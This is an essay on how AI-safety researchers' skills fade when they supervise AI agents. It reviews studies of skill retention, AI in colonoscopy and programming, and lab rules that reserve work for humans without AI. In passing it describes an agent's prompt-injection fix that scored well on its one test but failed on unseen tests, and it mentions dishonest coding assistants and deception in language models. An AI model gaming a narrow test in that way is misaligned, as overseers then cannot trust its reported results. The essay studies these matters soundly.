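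How well someone first learned the skill probably matters most for deciding who needs practice. Experimenters study this through overlearning, which means practising beyond the point of getting a task right. A trainee who needs ten attempts to perform a procedure without a mistake and then does five more has done 50 per cent overlearning. Earlier reviewers thought overlearning was the most important influence on how long skills last. Arthur and colleagues found only a small effect in their own data, but just 30 of their 178 results came with any information about overlearning, and the amounts varied little. They also note that people often stop making mistakes well before they stop improving, so someone with a perfect score may not have mastered the task.

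In *Lifetime Maintenance of High School Mathematics Content* (1991), Harry Bahrick and Lynda Hall tested people on school algebra up to fifty years after they had learned it. Those who had taken calculus or more advanced mathematics at university had lost very little, even if they had not used algebra since. Those who had done equally well at school but had taken no university mathematics did hardly better than guessing. The advanced courses had made the first group use algebra for several more years, on harder problems.

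If research skills fade in the same way, a year of supervising agents would erode the skills of someone with ten years' experience debugging experiments much less than those of someone with six months' experience. A lab with limited time for practice might therefore give more of it to junior staff. But junior researchers' problem is partly never-skilling, so they need to keep learning new skills as well as maintain the ones they have.

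### Relearning and knowledge that lasts for decades

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Edgar Swift, a psychologist, taught himself to type over 50 days in the early 1900s, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days to compare his progress. Another early experimenter learned to type over five months of daily practice and tested himself after 25 years and after 50, when he was over 80. Tatel reports that people in these early studies were usually worse at first than when they had stopped, but needed less practice to regain their old level than they had first needed to reach it.

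Psychologists use "savings" to mean the share of the original learning time that a person saves when relearning a skill. If someone needed 50 hours to learn a task and 10 hours to relearn it, the savings are (50 − 10) / 50, or 80 per cent. This measure can show that a person still has part of a skill even when her first attempt at it after a break goes very badly.

Fast relearning helps a researcher who knows she will return to experiments next month and can spend her first two weeks getting back into practice. It helps much less if she has to decide today whether to trust a safety result. Tatel makes a similar point about resuscitation, where a rescuer's first chest compressions may decide whether the patient survives. Relearning also requires feedback. A typist can see her mistakes on the page, but a reviewer who approves a flawed experiment may never learn that it was flawed.

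Some knowledge lasts for decades with little use. In 1984 Bahrick published a study of 733 people who had learned Spanish at school or university, some of them fifty years earlier. Most had rarely used it since. They forgot much of it in the first three to six years, but what remained stayed nearly constant for up to 30 years before a final decline. People who had studied more Spanish, or earned better grades, kept more of it. Bahrick called this lasting knowledge the "permastore".

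These tests covered vocabulary, grammar and reading, so they measured knowledge more than skill. A researcher will probably remember for decades that an experiment needs a comparison group, but she may not notice which comparison is missing from an unfamiliar design, or find the line of code that gives credit for empty reports. This lasting knowledge could even mislead her, because she could still talk fluently about experiments after getting worse at finding their faults.

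### Whether occasional practice helps

In some of the experiments that Tatel collected, people had a few chances to perform the skill during the gap, such as an extra test or access to a simulator. Their accuracy declined about 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly. Over a year, this would add up to about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly the difference between falling to the 12th percentile and falling to the 32nd. The benefit was similar but not statistically significant for mixed measures, and unclear for speed. The comparison is mostly between different experiments, so something other than practice may explain part of the difference.

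In *Counteracting Skill Decay* (2014), Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank taught people to start up a simulated waste-water treatment plant, the kind of procedure that operators of automated plants seldom perform. Some participants later had one of four refreshers, such as running the procedure again or rehearsing it mentally, while others had none. The refreshers helped people keep what they had learned. But the experiment lasted only weeks, and starting up a plant follows fixed steps. It supports refreshers in general more strongly than it supports any particular kind for researchers, who rarely have a fixed procedure to rehearse.

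Tests can serve as refreshers too. Tatel suggests that organisations may benefit from testing employees occasionally, since people seemed to have lost less skill at a second test than the length of the gap would predict. A laboratory that tested its supervisors every few months would both learn who was losing skill and slow the loss.

### How to spread practice over the year

People generally perform better after spacing their practice out than after doing it all at once. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999) combined 63 studies and found an average advantage of 0.46 standard deviations, so the average person who spaced her practice did better than about 68 per cent of those who did not. The advantage was much smaller for complex tasks than for simple ones. Many of the gaps between practice sessions were also far shorter than the months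 between refresher courses.

Two studies of memory used longer gaps. Bahrick and three members of his family spent years learning 300 pairs of English and foreign words. Thirteen sessions held 56 days apart over two years left them remembering about as much as 26 sessions held 14 days apart over one year. In an experiment reported in 2008, Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues taught more than 1,350 people a set of facts, had them review the facts once and tested them later. For a test a year after the review, the best gap between learning and review was roughly three to five weeks, or about 5 to 10 per cent of that year.

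If these results carried over to research, a laboratory with twelve days a year for each supervisor's practice would do better to spread them out, one a month, than to hold a two-week course every December. Monthly days would suit short exercises, such as reading transcripts or checking a scoring program, but not a whole experiment, because a researcher may need several days to reach the problems worth practising on. Three or four days each quarter might work better for that. Nobody seems to have compared these schedules for researchers, and the studies of word pairs cannot show which is better.

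### From typing and resuscitation to research

None of the three meta-analyses gives a separate figure for research or programming. The nearest comparisons in Tatel are doctors returning to a job after a break. Trainee surgeons who had spent time on research felt that their surgical skills had slipped, and the senior doctors supervising them agreed. Military doctors back from deployment lacked confidence in procedures they had rarely performed while away. These findings are opinions about skill, not measurements. A study that tested medical students found that only 5 per cent could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills. But they had probably learned first aid in a short course, whereas surgeons and researchers train for years.

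Research differs from nearly all the tasks in these experiments in ways that could make the loss smaller or larger. Researchers have had much more practice than someone who learned to putt last week, which should slow the loss. But a research project combines coding, design and judgement over several months. These skills may fade at different rates, and losing one can be enough to spoil the result. For example, a researcher who still designs excellent controls but no longer reads code carefully could choose the right comparison and then calculate it with a faulty program.

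The experiments also study people who stop doing a task altogether, but a supervisor of AI agents still reads results and discusses experiments every day, which keeps some of her skills in partial use. That may protect her skills, or it may teach her to rely on the agents' summaries. Studies of professionals working with AI tools address the second possibility more directly. Part of her problem may also come from how quickly AI research changes, rather than from decay. Someone who remembered perfectly how to run an experiment in 2024 would still have to learn how people run them now.

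A laboratory should not schedule its researchers' training around a figure such as "half the gains in six and a half months". It can more safely assume that a supervisor's first attempt after a long break will be worse than her last attempt before the break, that she will recover faster than a beginner could learn, and that some practice in between will slow the loss. It also has good reason to worry more about people who had little experience before they stopped. These patterns appear across many kinds of task, but how large they are for research skills is unknown.

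A laboratory could measure how much its own researchers' skills fade. It would test them now without AI help in coding or analysis, for example by giving them three hours to find the errors planted in a small experiment. Six months later it would give them a different test of equal difficulty and compare those who had moved to supervising agents with those who had kept running experiments. The examiners would need to record each person's first attempt separately from later ones, and let those whose scores had dropped practise until they recovered. If the laboratory waits until most of its researchers have stopped running experiments, it will have no earlier scores to compare with and few active researchers left for the comparison group.

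## What happens to skill when professionals work with AI

Unlike the people in most experiments on skill decay, a supervisor of AI agents keeps working. Researchers have studied doctors, programmers and students in roughly this position. The results concern three different problems, though people often cite them together as proof that AI erodes skill.

- Worse performance without the tool: a doctor who has come to wait for a computer's prompts misses more on days when it is off. Her attention may have slipped rather than her skill, and she may recover within a week.
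- Less learning by newcomers, or never-skilling: a programmer who lets an assistant write her code finishes the task without finding out how the code works.
- Lasting loss in experts: someone who used to be good at the work stays worse at it after the tool has gone, and needs practice to recover.

Slipping attention might need only a change of routine, whereas the case for regular practice by senior staff depends mostly on lasting loss.

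### Endoscopists in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI tools that mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors did without such a tool after getting used to it.

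Four Polish clinics installed the AI tool in late 2021 for a trial in which it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

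Other things changed over the same months, however, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from the tool's. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come. They would have needed to compare these clinics with similar ones that didn't have the tool. If detection had fallen by six points there too, the tool would probably not be the cause.

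The results on days with the tool are another reason for doubt. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, more than on days without it but less than before it was introduced. In twenty randomised trials, such tools had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average, so one would expect doctors using the tool to beat their old rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors who were used to AI did worse than usual when it was off. A simpler explanation is that something lowered detection throughout the second period, both with and without the tool.

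Lack of practice can hardly explain the fall. The doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without the tool in three months, not many fewer than before, and people with decades of experience don't usually lose a fifth of their ability after such a small drop in practice. If the tool was responsible, it more likely changed how they looked for polyps. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps.

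In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with a reliable tool may shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov propose similar sessions for trainees. These proposals are untested, and the Polish results give little reason to expect much from them. The doctors there were already working without AI about half the time, so if the tool did harm their skills, alternating was not enough to prevent it.

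In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine.

### Studies in Norway and Japan that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The team recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more over 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

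| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, but the study was too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent. The less experienced doctors were still learning and were on average 17 months further on by the last phase, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm from the tool.

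Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the tool had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. This would reconcile the two studies, but it doesn't fit the results from Japan. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors who also alternated. One centre put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas seemed to get better even without the tool. But they could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the study did not compare them with doctors who never used AI. Responding to critics in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team concedes that studies of deskilling from these tools differ too much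 in length, population and method to allow a firm conclusion.

### Newcomers who learn with AI

Evidence about newcomers is better because several researchers have run randomised experiments. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Half could ask an AI chat assistant for help, and the rest had only web search and documentation. Everyone built two features with Trio and then took a quiz.

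Engineers with the AI assistant scored 17 per cent lower than those without it. The effect size was 0.738, so the average engineer with AI did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the group without it. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reports that the gap was widest on debugging questions. It gives median times of about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

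How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, the engineers who learned most asked follow-up questions, requested explanations, or asked about concepts while writing the code themselves. Those who handed the work to the AI scored lowest, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how programmers practise. But the engineers chose these approaches themselves, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such experiments, points out. People who ask a lot of questions may learn more with or without AI. The experiment therefore shows that access to an assistant reduced learning on average, but not that telling everyone to ask questions would prevent this.

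The software engineer Sean Goedecke complains in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people have treated the paper as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. The paper measured what people learned about one library in less than half an hour, and none of them lost a skill they already had.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of AI assistant, with the researchers rather than the students deciding what help students got. Nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used material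 from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. All the students then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the group without AI.

| Assistant | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

Bastani and colleagues describe students as doing worse once they lost access to GPT Base, but these students were studying new topics, so they had learned less rather than lost skills they already had. The guided tutor avoided this harm, but its users learned no more than students without AI, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. A junior researcher's output with agents may be equally poor evidence of what she has learned.

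These were schoolchildren using a 2023 model for a few hours, and later experiments have had mixed results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students with access to an assistant did better on a test they took without it. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to about the 61st percentile, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the rules during the test, and excluding them gave gains between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers identified them.

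*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes two more studies. In trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The decline was mostly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. Fan and colleagues studied 117 people and found that ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles, participants who could get AI help cheaply improved less than those who had none, but the difference was small enough that it could easily be chance.

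Working adults can also keep what they learn from AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites call-centre staff who stayed faster when their AI assistant broke down. The assistant had suggested replies to customers, and staff could presumably remember the good ones.

Across these experiments, people who got answers from AI usually learned less than people who got explanations or hints. Most participants chose how to use the AI, so the pattern may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. However, the Turkish experiment assigned students to an assistant at random, and its results were similar. A laboratory could reasonably ask new researchers to write their own analysis code and use agents only for explanations, though nobody has tested this rule on researchers.

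### Whether experts lose skill for good

When a study tested people without AI determines which of the three problems it can detect.

| Study | Test without AI | Worse without the tool? | Less learning by newcomers? | Lasting loss in experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On other days, while still using AI | Possibly; cause uncertain | Not studied | Not tested |
| Okumura and colleagues | On other days, while still using AI | No decline | Not studied | Not tested |
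| Pedersen and colleagues | After giving up AI | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change in six doctors |
| Shen and Tamkin | Straight after the task | Not tested | Yes | Not studied |
| Bastani and colleagues | After the practice sessions | Not tested | Yes with GPT Base, no with GPT Tutor | Not studied |
| Contractor and Reyes | Same session and a week later | Not tested | No; students learned more | Not studied |

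None of these studies shows a lasting loss of skill in experts, and only the Norwegian one tested for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in just one study, the Polish one.

To detect a lasting loss of skill, researchers could test experts, give a random half of them AI for several months, then take it away and retest everyone that day and again after a few weeks of ordinary work. If the AI group did worse than the others at first but caught up by the second retest, they had probably come to rely on the tool's prompts and soon lost the habit. If they were still behind, they had lost skill that ordinary work did not quickly restore.

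Even a good trial of this kind in colonoscopy might not apply to alignment research. A doctor using a polyp detector still moves the camera, looks at the bowel and decides what to remove. AI agents can write the code, run the experiment and summarise the results, so a supervisor may go months without doing any of these things. Her skills could fade from disuse as well as from misplaced trust in a tool, and the colonoscopy studies barely test disuse.

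### What Anthropic's staff reported

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and on interviews with 53 of them. About half of the survey respondents answered a general invitation on Slack. The survey team recruited the rest by writing directly to 207 people across 20 teams, 31 per cent of whom replied. Staff with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part. Respondents knew their answers were not anonymous, which may have made them reluctant to criticise the company's main product.

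Anthropic calls the central worry the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. One employee worried less about being unable to work alone than about being unable to use AI safely. Another said that people who hunt for a bug by hand learn how the system works, because they read a lot of unrelated code and documentation along the way, and that they miss this when Claude finds the bug at once. Of those surveyed, 55 per cent used Claude for debugging every day, and 42 per cent used it daily to understand code. A supervisor needs both skills to check an agent's work, and Shen and Tamkin's engineers fell furthest behind in debugging.

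Other staff disagreed. One said AI still made them think problems through and had sped up their learning in some areas. Another admitted to losing software engineering skills but expected to regain them if needed, and a few doubted such skills would be needed again. Someone else said they had lost only minor abilities, such as making charts, and could still write critical code "very well". A senior engineer felt fairly safe because they had learned to program the hard way and usually knew what the answer should look like, but thought a beginner would have to make a deliberate effort to keep improving. Several people also noticed that junior colleagues now took their questions to Claude instead of to them.

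Anthropic did not test anyone's skills, so all of this is opinion. The survey is therefore better evidence of a drop in staff's practice than of a drop in their ability.

The survey is also out of date. The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since overtaken. More than half of respondents said they could fully delegate at most 20 per cent of their work. A year later, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The two figures measure different things, but staff have probably had less hands-on practice since the survey.

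More recent evidence comes from Microsoft, where Choudhuri and colleagues asked 331 software developers what AI let them do that they could not do before (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 2026). About 45 per cent described doing familiar work faster, 37 per cent described work that had been beyond them, and 12 per cent described new kinds of work, such as directing agents. The question invited people to list gains, so the answers provide little evidence about losses. The researchers warn that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to judge it.

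Some of Anthropic's engineers had already started deliberately practising without Claude. One occasionally solved a problem alone even when Claude could certainly have done it. The engineer told the interviewers, "It helps me keep myself sharp," but nobody measured whether it did.

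## Reserving problems for work without AI

An engineer who occasionally solves a problem without Claude has to choose to each time, and will probably stop when deadlines are close. A team can make the habit a rule. Staff at an AI policy organisation did this because, as GPAI Policy Lab's *Protecting Cognitive Integrity* argues, people often don't notice when heavy AI use weakens their reasoning, so willpower alone won't protect them.

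### What a team can set aside

A team can reserve a whole problem. The researcher who studied dishonest coding assistants might take on a similar question with no AI help in design, coding or analysis. She would practise every step, including giving up on an approach that isn't working, but the project would take her weeks.

A team can also reserve one stage of every project for work without AI. For example, a researcher might write down her hypothesis, controls and expected result before asking an agent for a design, or read fifty transcripts before opening the agent's summary of them. This takes hours and is part of the real project. Writing her own plan first helps because once she has seen the agent's design, she is likely to adjust it rather than think of a different one.

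A team can also reserve a fixed period for work without AI. On the half-joking website No AI Fridays, a programmer urges software teams to switch off their coding assistants one day a week, write code by hand and read the documentation. The only company on the site's list is HTMX, which makes a tool for building web pages. Partners at Boston Consulting Group recommend "days without AI", modelled on school tests without a calculator, according to Lubnina's column *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»* in the Russian outlet Kommersant. The software company Atlassian publishes instructions for a team to spend one workday using AI wherever it can and another without it. It doesn't ask for perfect compliance, because it wants teams to learn where AI helps.

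| What the team reserves | Skills it exercises most | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A whole problem | Every step of research | Mistakes that agents make and people don't |
| The hypothesis and design | Making a worry precise; thinking of rival explanations | Code and data |
| The first look at data | Reading raw outputs; noticing what a score hides | Choosing the question |
| The first draft of a paper | Interpreting results; finding gaps in one's own understanding | Code, unless the writer checks the draft against it |
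| One day a week | Whatever falls on that day, often coding | Tasks that take longer than a day |

A fixed day is the easiest of these to organise and the easiest to dodge, since people can leave the difficult debugging until Monday.

### Rules that laboratories already follow

John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University who studies language models, wrote a *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication* for his students. It requires a person to write the first draft of everything, from papers to Slack messages, though AI may help with diagrams. Students must also be able to answer a reasonable first follow-up question about their work without consulting an AI assistant. He expects them to use agents for coding.

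Hewitt worries that people's skills atrophy without use, and that students may never develop them. He accepts this for some skills, such as working directly with neural network code, which he loves but thinks may matter less in future. But he thinks people will always need to think and communicate clearly. He keeps AI out of the first draft because writing exposes gaps in understanding. He often notices a detail he had glossed over only when he writes out the mathematics. He also finds that AI text anchors whoever edits it, even when they change a lot of it.

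Drafting can also expose faults in code. If a student writes out her method and then sees that the agent's program does something different, she has found a bug or a misunderstanding. If the agent had derived the equations from its program, they would probably have matched it and nobody would have looked further. So a supervisor who only edits agents' drafts may lose a way of catching errors, which is a reason to keep practising drafting. But Hewitt bases this on his own experience and has not compared students who draft with students who edit.

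Hewitt's follow-up rule makes students read code they didn't write. If a student reports that her agent fixed a bug that made little difference, but she doesn't understand the bug, Hewitt can't tell what it means for earlier results, so she has to go back and find out. He expects students to know what colleagues would sensibly ask about, not every detail of a program. The rule may therefore miss a bug that makes a result look better than it is, if nobody thinks to ask about that part of the code.

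Nico Schuck runs a neuroscience laboratory at the University of Hamburg. In The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs*, he recalls building a complex analysis program with some colleagues within a day at the group's annual retreat, which shocked everyone else. PhD students asked whether anyone would still give them time to develop skills slowly, and whether funders would come to see work without AI as too expensive.

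*Lab Policy on the Use of Generative and Agentic AI* (Schuck, 2026) leaves developing questions, interpreting results and writing arguments to people in most cases. It also reserves some coding for them, because implementing a model yourself "is often where the thinking happens". The policy allows AI to do formatting and routine scripts. Schuck suggests that people who can't tell whether a task is worth doing themselves should do it.

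A group at the University at Buffalo goes further. Under its *genai policy* (2026), members don't use AI for writing, brainstorming, developing methods or anything else that needs careful thought. They are generally comfortable with AI for debugging and exploratory plots, but admit that this is a slippery slope.

| Task | Hewitt's group | Schuck's group | Buffalo group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of text | By hand | By hand | By hand |
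| Ideas and methods | No rule | Mostly by hand; AI may criticise | By hand |
| Code | Agents expected | Basic models often by hand; routine code may go to AI | AI allowed for debugging and plots |

The strictest of these groups therefore lets AI do the debugging, although that is the skill in which the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind. A rule at DevPsyLab, a psychology group, would protect debugging skill a little better. People there must write the first draft of their code themselves and may use AI for troubleshooting only afterwards.

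Some laboratories relax their rules as people gain experience. JRaviLab's *LLM use guidelines for research trainees* advise against using AI for any writing task that a trainee has done alone fewer than 10 to 20 times, and any coding task done fewer than 5 to 10 times. The Ross-Ibarra Lab at the University of California, Davis, sets different limits for beginners and experts. Schuck lets trainees hand over tasks they already do well. Such rules address never-skilling but not skill decay, because a senior supervisor has done every task many times and could give all of them to agents. To prevent skill decay, a laboratory would have to make experts keep doing some of the tasks they are good at.

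None of these groups reports testing whether its rules preserve anyone's skill.

No frontier AI company or government safety institute appears to have published a comparable rule. The closest example is GPAI Policy Lab, whose staff must not turn to AI first when a task calls for reasoning or analysis. They work out their own plan and arguments, and then may ask AI to attack them. They can use AI from the start for translation, formatting and research. One reader asked whether the ban covers someone who shares half-formed thoughts with an AI while looking for relevant papers, and the rule doesn't make this clear. Elsewhere in business, the startup Clay tells staff that writing is thinking and that a document should take longer to write than to read, as Walk (2026) reports in *Does Your Startup Have an AI Writing Policy Yet?*

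Frontier companies may be pushing the other way. In a second-hand account from March 2026, Africa reports that Anthropic seems to want AI to do as much of everyone's job as possible.

### Which skills the reserved work should exercise

Africa's forecast is a reason not to reserve most coding for work without AI. He sorts research tasks by features such as how easily someone can check the result and how well specified the task is. In March he expected AI to take over nearly all clearly specified execution, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model, within 6 to 12 months. He expected no such change within 18 months for the work of turning vague concerns into precise questions. AI might roughly double people's productivity at that work by suggesting candidates, but people would still have to judge them. As execution gets easier, each good decision about direction guides more work,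 so senior judgement becomes more valuable. On this view, a laboratory should spend its hours without AI on questions such as what exactly would count as deception.

The reply is that researchers learn judgement by carrying out experiments, and an example from Africa himself supports this. Google DeepMind had a strong team working on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge reach the right answer. The team ran into many problems that were hard to anticipate, such as juries whose members judged too similarly.

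The team might have learned as much by reading an agent's report of the same failures. If researchers gain judgement from seeing how experiments turn out, agents should help them gain it faster, because they can read fifty results in the time they once needed to produce one. But if they gain it by struggling with a problem before they know the answer, reading fifty summaries may teach them less than doing one project. The Turkish students did worse after practising with ordinary ChatGPT, which is some evidence for the second view, but nobody seems to have run a similar test on research judgement.

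Africa also wants to hire people who already have good judgement, but he doesn't explain where their successors would get it. He admits his forecast could fail in the other direction too. Judgement may be a kind of search that AI systems can learn, which would shrink even senior researchers' advantage.

Until someone settles this, a laboratory could reserve the framing of questions for its senior staff, who have done the rest of the work many times, and give newcomers small problems to work through from beginning to end.

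### How Thurston's results emptied a field

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston recalled how researchers left his first field, the study of foliations, after he quickly proved several dramatic theorems. Foliations divide a space into thin layers, like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay away from the field because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. Yet he thought that many interesting and approachable questions remained.

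He blamed his papers, which relied on background he didn't explain, so newcomers found them very hard to learn from. He also blamed his assumption that other mathematicians wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for proving theorems.

Later he turned to three-dimensional spaces and conjectured that all of them have a certain geometric structure. He proved this for a large class of cases, but put most of his effort into explaining how he thought. He sent notes to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on them. He was slow to publish all the proofs he knew, which left others room to find their own and get the credit. Many mathematicians came to understand the subject well, and some of their proofs led to interesting new concepts.

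Before he made the conjecture, Thurston had spent years developing his intuition and judgement through constructions, examples and proofs, starting as an undergraduate. This supports the reply to Africa, although the evidence is one exceptional mathematician's memory of his own career.

Thurston's essay is also a defence of that career, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote it often forget this. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had cited his work on three-dimensional spaces in an article critical of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they praised his reply but complained that it steered the discussion away from whether readers can rely on published results. Thurston himself regretted not publishing more.

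Agents that produce results faster than people can absorb them could drive newcomers away from a topic in the same way, even while good questions remain. Thurston's remedy was to leave people important work and teach them enough to do it. He risked little by waiting for them, but a company that leaves a safety question to its slower human researchers may release the model before they answer it.

### Human baselines as reserved work

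A company can avoid this delay by giving the same problem to people and agents separately. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study that did this, though to compare the two rather than to give anyone practice. Anthropic's blog carries the study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

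The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten known failures of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to what the user believes). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. Chen and colleagues scored each test by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

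closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A perfect score is 1, so a method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap it closed on each of three to five tests, so it got zero if even one test showed no improvement. Methods were also rejected if they made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

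For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. They could use AI to search for papers and write up an idea, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas. The researchers therefore practised devising a method without AI, but not debugging or reading outputs, and they could not revise an idea after seeing its score.

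The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea improved results on every test without damaging the model's other abilities.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could learn from their attempts. The agents also made roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure, while people contributed about four ideas. Even if all these scores came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be expected to be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four about 1.0. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

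Agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, in 30 runs of each kind. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. But all the agents began by reading a survey of earlier research, so both groups had plenty of human ideas to draw on.

People had also chosen what to measure beforehand, and that choice mattered a great deal. In one trial, Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single test of prompt injection, in which a model reads material containing hidden hostile instructions. The winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test. On two similar tests that the agents had not seen, it closed 2 per cent on one and made the model worse on the other. Designing a good set of tests may therefore be a better use of reserved time than competing with agents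 to score well on them. It is also similar to the work that Africa expects AI to take over late.

A laboratory that wants to know whether its agents outperform its staff needs a human baseline, and staff get practice while producing it. The laboratory could improve this exercise for its own researchers by letting them run their methods, read the outputs and try again, while excluding AI from whichever of these skills it wants to preserve.

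When the agents' method scores better, the laboratory can use it and lose only the researchers' time. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, eight hours of work on an idea cost $1,200. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, not counting the computers that trained the models. A laboratory that had kept agents off the problem would have had a less safe model, and for three of the failures it would have had no usable method.

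Still, the human work had some value as research. For deception, the best human idea used the same basic mechanism as the agents' best method, training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives otherwise.

### Enforcement, motivation and the choice of problems

Nobody can reliably tell from a finished design whether a person or an AI thought of it. Chen and colleagues tracked the researchers' time, ran originality checks and had a second expert review each idea, but someone determined to cheat could probably have got past all three. DevPsyLab requires full transcripts of conversations with AI, but it can't see any that people leave out. Schuck relies on openness and writes in The Transmitter that a culture of discussing AI use has mattered more than any single rule.

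Hewitt's follow-up question may work better than any of these because it tests what the student understands. GPAI Policy Lab similarly watches for people getting worse at defending their work aloud while their written work stays good. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method and reasoning in a document that it could not change once it had seen the result. A similar dated record would help researchers who reserve a hypothesis or design for themselves. They could write down their own version and reasoning before opening an agent's proposal, and a colleague could then compare the record with the proposal.

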